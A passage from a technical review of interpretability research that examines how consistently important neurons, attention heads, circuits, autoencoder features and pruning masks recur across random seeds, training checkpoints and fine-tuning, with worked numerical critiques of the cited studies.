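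The overall arrangement of neurons can match across models even where single neurons don't. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that make a set of related tokens (such as years) more likely become more common after the middle layers. Neurons that make such sets less likely become much more common near the end of the network.

### Attention heads and what they attend to

For each token, an attention head divides a total of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, according to how much information it takes from each. These shares form a table with one row and one column per token. Tables from two networks line up automatically if both networks process the same text.

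Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared such tables across 26 model configurations. They trained 50 models from different seeds for each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and five for each 12-layer configuration. For each head, they used cosine similarity (1 for tables with the same proportions, 0 for tables with no overlap) to find the most similar head in the same layer of every other model, then averaged the similarity scores of these matches.

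Heads in the middle layers were generally the hardest to match. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across layers, most matches still came from a similar depth, and Gurnee and colleagues found the same for neurons. A role's approximate depth is therefore much more consistent between seeds than its exact position.

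A similarity of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds, because the entries of these tables are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. Suppose one head always attends to the current token and another spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. On a text of n tokens, their similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n),

which is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for fifty, although the heads do quite different things. Bali and colleagues found that similarity between seeds fell sharply as they lengthened their prompts from five to fifty tokens. Part of that fall may come from this arithmetic.

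The high scores in the early and late layers may not reflect shared roles, because heads in those layers also resemble the other heads in their own layer, so almost any of them would be a good match. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive, so a score of 0.70 there may reflect a more specific resemblance than a higher score elsewhere. The scores therefore can't be converted into a share of heads that have a counterpart. Comparing heads one by one can also miss roles that several heads share, like the pieces of attention layers that Bushnaq and colleagues found.

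Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam, a common training algorithm, and with AdamW, a version that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient update. AdamW made the heads of deeper models more similar across seeds and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Within the later layers, ablating the heads that were hardest to match tended to affect the model more, though the correlations were small and noisy.

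### How an algorithm can outlast its heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They had one training run per size, so they could compare checkpoints and model sizes but not seeds. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

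They studied one task most closely. The model reads that John and Mary went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should predict "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, this takes three steps:

| Step | Type of head | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Induction heads | Detect that John has already appeared |
| 2 | S-inhibition heads | Steer the next step away from John |
| 3 | Name-mover and copy-suppression heads | Copy Mary to the end; make the repeated name less likely |

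Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, as other heads took over. A list of name movers from 20 billion tokens would therefore be partly wrong by 40 billion, even though the model still copied the right name in the same way. Successor heads, which turn "11" into "12" and help with a task about years, also changed. Head 9 in layer 5 lost this role towards the end of training as head 0 in layer 11 took it on.

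To check that the algorithm for the John and Mary task really stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues measured each step with a ratio:

effect of ablating the heads of the expected type / effect of ablating all heads that could do that step.

Suppose ablating all the heads lowers the model's preference for Mary by 4 units, and ablating only the name-mover and copy-suppression heads lowers it by 3, a ratio of 75%. If one head stops acting as a name mover and another starts, the ratio stays at 75%, because the calculation uses whichever heads have that role at each checkpoint.

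The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Larger models used much the same steps, but some also had heads specialised in detecting repeated tokens, which the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked.

This is good evidence that the main route survived. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the computation, which could change without clearly affecting the ratios. Tigges and colleagues applied this test to only one task and warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

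They compared circuit membership on all four tasks and found it more stable in the larger models, but in a task about gendered pronouns it changed considerably even late in training. Anani and colleagues note that Méloux and colleagues found the search method to be unstable, so some of this change may be noise.

### Many runs of the same model

*PolyPythias* compares the behaviour of ten seeds at each model size. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It settled at about 0.5. With four options, each chosen equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5% of the questions. We should not expect models that disagree this often to have identical circuits.

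Average accuracy was much more consistent. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were among the ten with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden jumps in training loss. Someone who studied one randomly chosen run of that size would have a one-in-five chance of picking an outlier.

Van der Wal and colleagues did not compare heads or circuits, but *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) used their 14-million-parameter models to track heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared at roughly the same checkpoints in every seed.

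Sometimes one seed leads to a different solution from the others. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models that match opening and closing brackets. In most runs, attention in layer 1 specialised in the task. A model trained from one additional seed reached similar accuracy on distant brackets with attention in layer 0 instead.

### One family of solutions in different mixes

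In very small networks, researchers can work out the algorithm in enough detail to say which parts of it vary. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on group operations. A group is a set of actions in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single action in the set. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group. The network receives two rearrangements and must name the one that results from doing one and then the other.

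Chughtai and colleagues argue that the networks turn each action into a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and find the action whose matrix fits the product. Each group has a limited number of basic ways, called irreducible representations, to turn its actions into matrices. A network can use one or combine several.

Addition on a seven-hour clock is a simple example. The irreducible representations here are rotations at different frequencies. At frequency k, a possible answer d hours from the correct one gets a score of cos(2πkd/7).

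| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Network with frequency 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Network with both | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

All three networks give the right answer the highest score. They use the same kind of algorithm, but a neuron that tracks frequency 1 has no counterpart in the network that uses only frequency 2.

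Chughtai and colleagues trained networks from 50 random seeds on the rearrangements of five objects. Most often a network learned two representations, usually the same pair, but some networks learned more and some learned different ones. One representation never appeared. In the network they examined most closely, 119 of the 128 neurons were used for one representation, seven were used for another and two were never active. In a network that didn't learn the main representation, those 119 neurons would have no counterpart, even though both networks solved the task in the same general way.

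They call this weak universality, meaning that the networks all learn solutions from one family, but which ones each network learns is partly arbitrary. Their results contradict strong universality, the claim that every network learns the same features and circuits.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) disputes this account of the family. It found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, and argues that they count how many cosets (subsets of related actions) contain both the true result and the candidate answer. The dispute is about what the networks have in common, and doesn't change the finding that they vary between seeds.

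Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" also depends on how detailed the description is. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways networks can do clock addition, both of which place the numbers on a circle. The first multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles. The second averages the two points and then finds the direction of the average from the circle's centre. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Transferring an edit from one network to the other still requires the details to match.

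### When the measuring tool also depends on a seed

Some comparisons use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that represents a model's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a long list. Its width is the number of features on the list. Each autoencoder has its own random seed, so two trained on the same model can learn different features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured this on a Google model that turns text into lists of numbers. They trained autoencoders from different seeds and counted the features that matched:

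| Width | Features with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54% |

The share falls with width, but the number of matched features rises from 470 to almost 18,000. Peng and colleagues theorise that small autoencoders find the most common features and larger ones add rarer features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds at a width of about 131,000, on one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The share also depended on the type of autoencoder.

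Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that don't match across seeds have little effect individually but often describe a part of the signal that every seed captures. One autoencoder might describe a position on a map by its distance north and east, and another by its distance north-east and north-west. None of the four directions match, but either pair can describe any position on the map.

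A high match rate can also mislead. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared autoencoders across nine seeds of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and found matches for 98% of the feature directions. But an autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's signals worse than guessing their average would. After McCann rotated the second model's signals to fit the first, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its own model.

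McCann concludes that the models differ by an essentially random rotation, but this is hard to reconcile with the 98%. The model has 512 dimensions, so after a random rotation even the best of several thousand matches should have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, but McCann reports an average above 0.9. The similarity may be this high because the autoencoders started from the same random directions and many of these hardly moved. The reconstruction test is more convincing, because it checks whether the features work in the other model.

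Autoencoders therefore need the same repeatability check as masks, which means training two on one model from different seeds before comparing models. Repeated sampling can make some tools much more consistent. Anani and colleagues ran their certified circuit search with 40 different seeds on an unchanged image classifier. Even for the ten least stable image categories, any two of the resulting circuits had a Jaccard overlap above 0.95.

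## Following the set through one training run

Each weight keeps its position throughout a training run, so we can compare masks from different checkpoints without matching units first. Few researchers have done this for language models. Most of the evidence that important weights settle early comes from studies of image classifiers between 2018 and 2020. Little of that evidence concerns the weights behind one behaviour, since much of it treats the network as a whole.

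### Tracking a set across checkpoints

To track a set, we save checkpoints during training and score the weights at each one, using the same method, density and kind of probe data. We then plot how much each checkpoint's set overlaps with the previous checkpoint's set and with the final set. We need both plots because the overlap between consecutive checkpoints can stay high even when small changes add up to a large one over the run.

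Suppose one model's set keeps 95% of its weights from each checkpoint to the next, and the weights that leave never return. Also suppose a second model's set never changes, but the scoring method is noisy, so any two measurements of the set share 95% of their weights.

| Checkpoints apart | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting set | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| Fixed set, noisy method | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

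The two models look the same if we compare only neighbouring checkpoints. Over longer distances, drift lowers the overlap further and noise does not.

The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints also depends on how often we save them. With twice as many checkpoints, the drifting set would keep about 97.5% of its members from one to the next, even though it changes just as fast. Neighbours tend to become more alike late in training because developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Weights that hardly move keep their ranks.

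The set is not very informative at checkpoints where the model can't yet do the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked circuits for five tasks through the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. On three of the tasks, accuracy stayed near chance for most of the main training stage, so ablation could do little to lower it.

Summary statistics of a network's weights don't show which positions matter. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, divided training runs into phases using 14 such statistics, including the average size and the variance of the weights. All 40 of their runs on CIFAR-100 images passed through the same phases in the same order, while runs that learned clock-style addition took several different routes. But the average and variance of a matrix stay the same if its weights swap places, so two runs can go through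 the same phases even if their important weights are in different positions. Similarly, van der Wal and colleagues found that training dynamics were highly consistent across their 50 language-model runs, but this doesn't show that the important weights were in the same positions.

### Copying a network partway through training

Another way to ask when a network settles is to copy it during training and see whether the copies end up in the same place. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, call this instability analysis:

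1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies.
3. Train both to the end, each with its own random data order and its own random distortions of the images.
4. Blend the two finished networks in different proportions and measure the error of each blend.

The barrier is the error of the worst blend minus the average error of the two finished networks. Ainsworth and colleagues used the same measure to check their matching, but with loss instead of error. For example, if the finished networks have error rates of 8% and 9% and the worst blend has 30%, the barrier is 21.5 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues tried 30 blends per pair and counted a network as stable if the barrier was below 2 points.

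When they made the copies before any training, every network except the smallest had a large barrier, with the worst blends no better than random guessing. The barrier then vanished after these shares of training:

| Network | Images | Full network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
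| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

The figures are based on error on test images. Judged by error on training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point tested.

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could by itself explain the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this in ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every pair of copies for a full-length run, however late they made the copies. The barriers were indistinguishable from those measured without the extra training. The result therefore depends on the state of the network at step k, at least in these two models.

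The experiment doesn't test whether the important positions settle even earlier than the rest of the network, though the last column seems to show that they do. Frankle and colleagues took the masks from networks that had finished training and applied them to weights from step k. A mask from the end of training can therefore work well at step 500 even if a mask calculated at step 500 would be quite different.

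A vanishing barrier doesn't guarantee that the copies have the same important weights either. Suppose two weights receive the same signal and feed the same output, so only their sum matters. One copy ends with the values 0.9 and 0.1, the other with 0.1 and 0.9. The sum is 1 in every blend, so the barrier is zero, but the important weight differs between the copies. Large networks contain many near-duplicates, so this could happen often. *Model Merging* (2026) interprets Frankle and colleagues' results as showing that connected networks from one starting point share the same winning ticket. One ticket may work for both networks, but that is a weaker claim than that a separate search in each would find the same positions.

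These experiments are old, but the basic pattern has held up. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the test with a deeper network, ResNet-110, on CIFAR-100, and the barrier was again smaller when the copies separated later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes forked runs of this kind as a way to test whether an explanation of one checkpoint still holds after more training. It also reports a conjecture by Lubana and colleagues that if a barrier remains between two networks after allowing for the order of their units, the networks must work by different mechanisms. If the conjecture is right, such a barrier is evidence that roles have changed, but the conjecture doesn't cover networks with no barrier between them.

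### Changing a single weight

In Frankle and colleagues' experiment, the copies see different data at every step after they separate. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed that randomness in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network, changed one copy's weights slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order, with software settings that make the arithmetic repeatable. Without the change, the two copies stayed identical.

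They mostly used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Altering one weight by a tiny amount before training was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished networks. The change was smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware produces, which fits Jordan's result with a single flipped bit. Changes of the same sizes made about 125 steps in, 0.5% of the way through training, produced much smaller barriers. From halfway through, only very large changes, at 10% of the scale of the starting weights, still produced a barrier.

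Reordering the units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably learned different functions, not the same function with the units in another order. A better matching method might find an order that works, but the method they used does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights, so it should have had some effect here.

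Kwok and colleagues made the network more robust by raising the learning rate from a low value over the first 20% of training instead of the first 2%, and by making the network wider with fewer layers. Each method lowered the barriers, and the two together lowered them further, but changes made before the first training step still had an effect.

Some of the set may still carry over despite instability at the start. Tscheschner and colleagues' networks shared their starting weights, and their masks still overlapped far more than expected by chance. Kwok and colleagues did not compare masks, so we don't know how much overlap remains when a barrier appears. They also tested the language models BERT and OLMo, but only in fine-tuning.

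The nearest equivalent for pretraining is *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026), which trained 32 GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters from scratch, four for each of eight seeds. At step 200 of 9,536, Speck and Shepard replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch for three of the four models and left the fourth model's batch unchanged. The four models for each seed had identical weights before that step and saw identical data afterwards.

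| At the end of training | One text replaced | Different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier in loss | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3.0% |
| Distance between weights | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |

Replacing the text moved the weights a long way but created little barrier. Most of the movement came long after the replacement. The distance was 0.4% of the distance between seeds after 50 steps, 2.5% after 100, and 41% by the middle of training. The results were similar whether the new text was fluent prose or random characters.

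Speck and Shepard conclude that the models stayed in the same region of low loss. The 3% figure makes the models look a little closer than they are, because the barrier between models from different seeds is so high that almost any other barrier looks small beside it. A rise of 0.148 in loss raises perplexity by 16%, which is modest but clearly above zero. Speck and Shepard also tried only one step, so the experiment can't show when the barrier vanishes. Replacing one text is also a much milder disturbance than changing the data order for the rest of the run.

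The result is a reason to be cautious about update masks and other measures based on how far weights move, because two versions of a model can have very different weights and still predict text about equally well.

### When pruning masks stop changing

Early-bird tickets are the best-known evidence that masks themselves settle early. Haoran You and colleagues introduced them in *Drawing Early-Bird Tickets* (2019), hoping to avoid the long training that the lottery ticket procedure needs. According to *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025), the method trains the full network for a few epochs, computes a mask at intervals to mark which parts it would prune, and stores the latest masks in a queue. When the Hamming distances between these masks fall below a threshold, the method prunes the network and trains only what remains.

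*OrthoReg* (2020), which builds on the method, puts the typical stopping point at around 10% of the planned epochs. The pruned networks then matched or beat the full ones in accuracy. Results were worse with extreme pruning, such as removing 75% of the network, because this also removed important connections.

Researchers first tested the idea on convolutional image classifiers, and later on image generators and networks that process graphs. *Early Transformers* (2024) applied the test to transformers, comparing the masks of consecutive epochs. It covered the full training of vision transformers but only the fine-tuning of language models. In *EarlyBERT* (2021), Chen and colleagues had already applied the early-bird method to both the pretraining and fine-tuning of BERT, an older language model.

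The test can miss gradual change because it compares masks from nearby epochs, although the queue helps by including several epochs. A mask based on the size of weights also changes slowly, because a large weight needs many updates to become small. Agreement over a few epochs therefore does not show that the mask will match the one from the end of training. The evidence for early-bird tickets is that the pruned networks train well, and several different masks may produce networks that do.

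The threshold also needs to suit the density. As explained earlier, two masks of density d that share a fraction x of their weights differ at 2d(1 − x) of all positions. Suppose that the threshold is 10% of positions:

| Density of the masks | Shared weights needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 0% |

Any two masks at the 1% density typical of important subsets would therefore pass a threshold that works for moderate pruning, even if they shared no weights. Jaccard or one-sided overlap avoids this problem.

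*LOFT* (2022) avoids masks and compares rankings of filters, the small pattern detectors in an image network. Its distance builds on the sum

F = Σ |i − σ(i)|,

where i is a filter's rank at one checkpoint and σ(i) its rank at another, with extra weight for some positions in the ranking. If the first and second filters swap places, F is 2, and if the second and third swap, it is also 2. A mask that keeps the top two filters would register only the second swap. The ranking therefore reveals movement that the mask misses, and it is less sensitive to small changes around the cut-off.

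### Stable directions and changing weights

Other research studies directions in the space of all weights. Moving along a direction changes many weights together in fixed proportions, such as raising weight A by two units for every unit that weight B falls. The loss curves sharply along some directions and is almost flat along most. The directions with the sharpest curvature are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

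Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies in the steepest directions. They took k directions, where k is the number of image categories, and calculated

f = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²,

where g is the whole gradient and g_top is the part of it that lies in those directions. In three small image networks with ten categories, f started low and soon rose close to 1. Ten directions therefore contained nearly all of the gradient, although the networks had many thousands of weights or more.

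They also checked whether the space spanned by these directions lasts. They calculated the share of each later direction that lay inside the earlier space and averaged the shares:

overlap = (1/k) Σ ‖P vᵢ‖²,

where the vᵢ are the later directions and P keeps only the part inside the earlier space. After about the first 100 steps, the overlap stayed substantial over long stretches of training. The next ten directions did not last in this way.

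A stable space doesn't imply that learning happens in a fixed set of weights. One reason is that the gradient can turn within the space. If the space allows any combination of changes to weights A and B, the gradient can point entirely along A at one step and entirely along B at another, so the weight with the largest gradient changes while the space stays the same. Gur-Ari and colleagues note that the individual eigenvectors sometimes rotate quickly inside the space, even while the space hardly changes.

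Second, a direction usually involves many weights to similar degrees, so a slight turn can change which ones rank highest. Suppose a direction's entries follow a bell curve, and it turns until its cosine similarity with the old direction is 0.9. Gur-Ari and colleagues' measure gives an overlap of 0.9², or 0.81, which looks stable, but only about half of the entries that were in the largest 1% are still there after the turn.

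Most of the learning may also happen outside the steepest directions. In a narrow valley, the gradient points mostly at the steep sides, while the way down runs along the gently sloping floor. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) questions the assumption that the steepest directions matter most for learning in networks trained to solve physical equations. It ranks directions by how much of the gradient they contain rather than by their curvature, so both the number of directions chosen and the directions themselves can change during training.

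The original result does not extend straightforwardly to language models. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so it would have far more than ten steep directions if their number still matched the number of categories.

### What happens during language-model pretraining

The best direct evidence concerns channels. A channel is one hidden unit in a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately, together with all the weights that lead into and out of it. Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, scored every channel by

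½ × mean of (activation × gradient)²,

which estimates the rise in loss from removing it. They applied the score to ten checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, from about one billion to four trillion training tokens, and kept the top 1% of channels in each layer.

At the earliest checkpoint, the Jaccard overlap with the final set was 0.005, the chance level for sets of this density. By the last checkpoint before the final one, it had risen to 0.467, so about 64% of each set was shared. Importance also became more concentrated. The top 1% of channels accounted for 18.6% of the total score at the start and 71.7% at the end. Cherilyn and Safaai report that this concentration settled earlier than the identities of the channels. Importance can therefore be concentrated in a few channels well before we can tell which channels will be in the final set.

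Some of the missing 36% may be noise. In a fully trained Llama 3.1 model, sets computed from encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and scientific papers had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.06. Most of that disagreement is probably due to the different kinds of text, but the score clearly depends strongly on its probe data. To separate drift from noise, we would need the overlap between two samples of the same kind of text at one checkpoint.

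Evidence of slow drift is clearer for whole layers. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped one layer at a time and counted how often the model's most likely next token changed. They repeated this at five points in the training of five language models, from roughly 10% of the way through to the end, and compared how the layers ranked at each point.

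| Checkpoints apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rank correlation | 0.906 | 0.831 | 0.730 | 0.675 |
| Expected if each step multiplies by 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.821 | 0.744 | 0.674 |

The second row gives the correlations that steady, accumulating drift would produce, and the measured correlations are very close to them. The fit may be partly luck, since the checkpoints were not evenly spaced, but noise alone would have given similar correlations however far apart the checkpoints were.

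The changes were also uneven across layers. The 20% of layers that changed most accounted for about two-thirds of the total change. In three models that Tao and colleagues tested on general text, mathematics and code, mostly the same layers changed for all three kinds of probe data, so the drift was not specific to one of them.

A layer's score can rise even if the rest of the model becomes less sensitive to it. In six runs of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, skipping a layer changed more predictions late in training than early on. By then, the layers were making larger changes to the signal passing through them. When Tao and colleagues compared disturbances of equal size, the later layers responded slightly less than they had early in training.

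Models also differ in how early the importance of their layers settles. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) compared OLMo, a dense model, with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Between 10,000 and 600,000 steps, the correlation between layer-importance profiles averaged 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.54 in OLMo. The comparison included just one model of each kind, so the difference could have causes other than the architecture.

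None of these studies tracks individual weights. A layer, or a channel with thousands of weights, can keep its rank while the important weights inside it change completely. No published study appears to have tracked the important weights for one behaviour, position by position, through a language model's pretraining. There also appears to be no full instability analysis of language-model pretraining, which would copy the model at many different steps and train the copies on different data orders.

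The first gap would be fairly easy to fill with the checkpoints that van der Wal and colleagues or Ettinger and colleagues have released. Scoring the weights at 20 checkpoints, once on each half of the probe data, would take 40 rounds and no training.

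## Supervised fine-tuning: how the set drifts, and whether freezing it protects a behaviour

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of the trained model, so we can compare their masks position by position. People who freeze an important subset of weights to protect a behaviour assume that the weights that mattered before fine-tuning still matter afterwards, and that the behaviour survives as long as those weights keep their values. Measurements on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model suggest that the first assumption is only partly true, and that the second can fail even when the first holds.

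### Earlier findings on what fine-tuning changes

Some earlier work gave reasons to expect the set to be stable. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a model for a task and then copied the new values of about 0.01% of its weights into the original model. This recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance, so a tiny set of weights can hold most of what fine-tuning adds. But they searched for the set after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the same weights mattered beforehand or that no other set would work.

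Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared roles instead of positions in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, which studied how a Llama model tracks which object is in which box. Largely the same circuit did the tracking before and after fine-tuning, but it did it better afterwards.

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT from several seeds and then removed the attention heads and feed-forward layers that contributed least. Every run began from the same pretrained weights, but the parts that survived varied between runs. The parts ranked lowest could also learn the task well when trained again, which suggests that many parts of BERT can nearly substitute for one another. If so, small differences between runs can decide which parts rank highest.

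### Tracking the top 1% through a series of tasks

Lin and colleagues tracked individual weights during fine-tuning to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages an ability the model learned earlier. They fine-tuned four models of seven to nine billion parameters on datasets covering, in turn, school mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, and general instructions and conversation. They published the detailed mask figures for Llama 3 8B.

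Their score is a running average of each weight's squared gradient g:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × g².

A single batch gives a very noisy gradient, and the averaging smooths out much of that noise. It also gives older gradients less weight in the score. A gradient from 100 steps ago counts 37% as much as the latest one, and a gradient from 500 steps ago counts less than 1% as much.

Gradients tend to be larger in some layers than in others, so Lin and colleagues rescale the scores within each layer:

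rescaled score = (score − lowest in layer) / (highest in layer − lowest in layer).

They then build the mask from the weights with the top 1% of rescaled scores across the whole network. The highest-scoring weight in every layer gets a rescaled score of 1, so one extreme weight can leave all the others in its layer close to 0 and out of the mask. If that weight's score later falls, many of the others can enter the mask at once.

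Every 500 steps, the method calculates a new mask of the weights with large gradients and freezes those weights until the next mask. Because it marks the weights to freeze, this mask differs from the update masks common in reinforcement learning research.

### What a Jaccard overlap of 44.7% means

Lin and colleagues compared later masks with the first one. The first row below gives their figures, the second converts them to a one-sided overlap, and the third shows what would happen if the set lost the same proportion of its original members in every quarter of the run.

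| Share of the run completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap with the first mask | 78.3% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 44.7% |
| Share of the first mask still in the set | 88% | 77% | 68% | 62% |
| Steady loss of 12.2% per quarter | 88% | 77% | 68% | 59% |

For masks of equal size, a Jaccard overlap of 44.7% means that 62% of the weights protected at first were still protected at the end, and 38% were replaced. Two random masks of this size would share 1%. The paper concludes that more than half were replaced, but this treats the Jaccard figure as the share that stayed.

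Some of the 38% may be noise. Lin and colleagues do not report how much two masks from different batches overlap when the model is unchanged. If the noise is constant, it can explain at most the first drop, to 88%, but not the continued fall after it. On this assumption, between 62% and 70% (62% divided by 88%) of the set lasted.

It is unclear when the first mask used in the comparison was made. The procedure begins with an empty mask, which would overlap with nothing, so it is presumably the mask from step 500. The mathematics dataset has about 8,500 problems, and three passes through it in batches of 64 take about 400 steps. If the stages ran as described, training had already moved on to programming by step 500, and the figures miss any change during the mathematics stage.

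The turnover was uneven across the network's 32 layers:

| Layers | 1–8 | 9–16 | 17–24 | 25–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 12.3% | 21.7% | 33.5% | 41.2% |

The flip rate is presumably the share of masked weights that changed. It can't be the share of all positions, because two masks that each cover 1% of a network differ at no more than 2% of its positions. Lin and colleagues don't specify whether the rates cover one 500-step interval or the whole run. They attribute the pattern to upper layers doing more task-specific work while lower layers handle stable features of language. That is plausible, but scores in the upper layers may also be noisier. Measuring an unchanged model twice would show whether they are.

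### Has the model changed, or the task?

The tasks changed during the run, and each mask reflects only the few hundred steps before it. A mask from the programming stage marks weights that are sensitive on programming examples, and one from the last stage marks weights that are sensitive on conversations. The set could therefore change even if the weights that matter for each task stayed the same.

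Lin and colleagues also compared the top 1% for different tasks:

| Tasks | Jaccard overlap | Share of each set in common |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | 0.42 | 59% |
| Mathematics and programming | 0.31 | 47% |
| Programming and logic | 0.28 | 44% |

The first and last masks of the run shared 62%, more than any of these pairs did, so a change of task alone could account for all the drift. Lin and colleagues found that the mask changed immediately after each switch of task. This is evidence that their method responds to new data, as they say, but it is also a reason not to treat the 38% difference as the rate at which weights lose their importance for a fixed behaviour.

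They did run one check on earlier tasks. At three stages of training, they added small amounts of noise to a sample of weights and measured how much the loss rose on examples from an old task. The rise correlated with the current score at 0.72 to 0.75, so weights that are sensitive on the new task also tend to be sensitive on the old one.

The masks could still differ a lot with a correlation of that size. If both measures followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.7, only about a quarter of the top 1% on one would be in the top 1% on the other. Real scores don't follow bell curves, so the actual overlap could be higher or lower. Testing whether the weights for mathematics last would require scoring mathematics problems at every checkpoint and comparing those masks.

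Freezing also affects which weights appear in the masks. A frozen weight still has a gradient, but training can't change the weight to reduce it. The gradient may therefore stay large and keep the weight in the mask, which would make the set look more stable than in ordinary fine-tuning. Or other weights may adapt to take over its function, which would make the set look less stable. We can't tell which effect is stronger without a run with no frozen weights.

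### Does updating the mask help?

If importance moves, a mask that follows it should protect the model better than a fixed one. Lin and colleagues tested this with an average score from 0 to 10 across the five datasets:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in random stages, nothing frozen | 7.44 | 7.90 |
| Fixed mask | 7.68 | 8.21 |
| Fixed mask, scores rescaled by layer | 7.82 | 8.36 |
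| Updated mask, no rescaling | 7.83 | 8.35 |
| Updated mask, scores rescaled by layer | 7.98 | 8.57 |

The complete method beat the ordinary fixed mask by 0.30 and 0.36 points, and by 0.30 on the other two models. But about half of the gain came from rescaling the scores, which can also be done with a fixed mask. When both methods used rescaling, updating the mask added 0.16 and 0.21 points. The complete method's score varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between repeated runs, so these gains are probably real, though modest.

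A fixed mask also prevented most of the forgetting that an updated one did. These are the relative losses in mathematics performance after training on the later tasks:

| Model | Random stages, nothing frozen | Fixed mask | Updated mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.5% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.1% | 6.8% | 5.7% |

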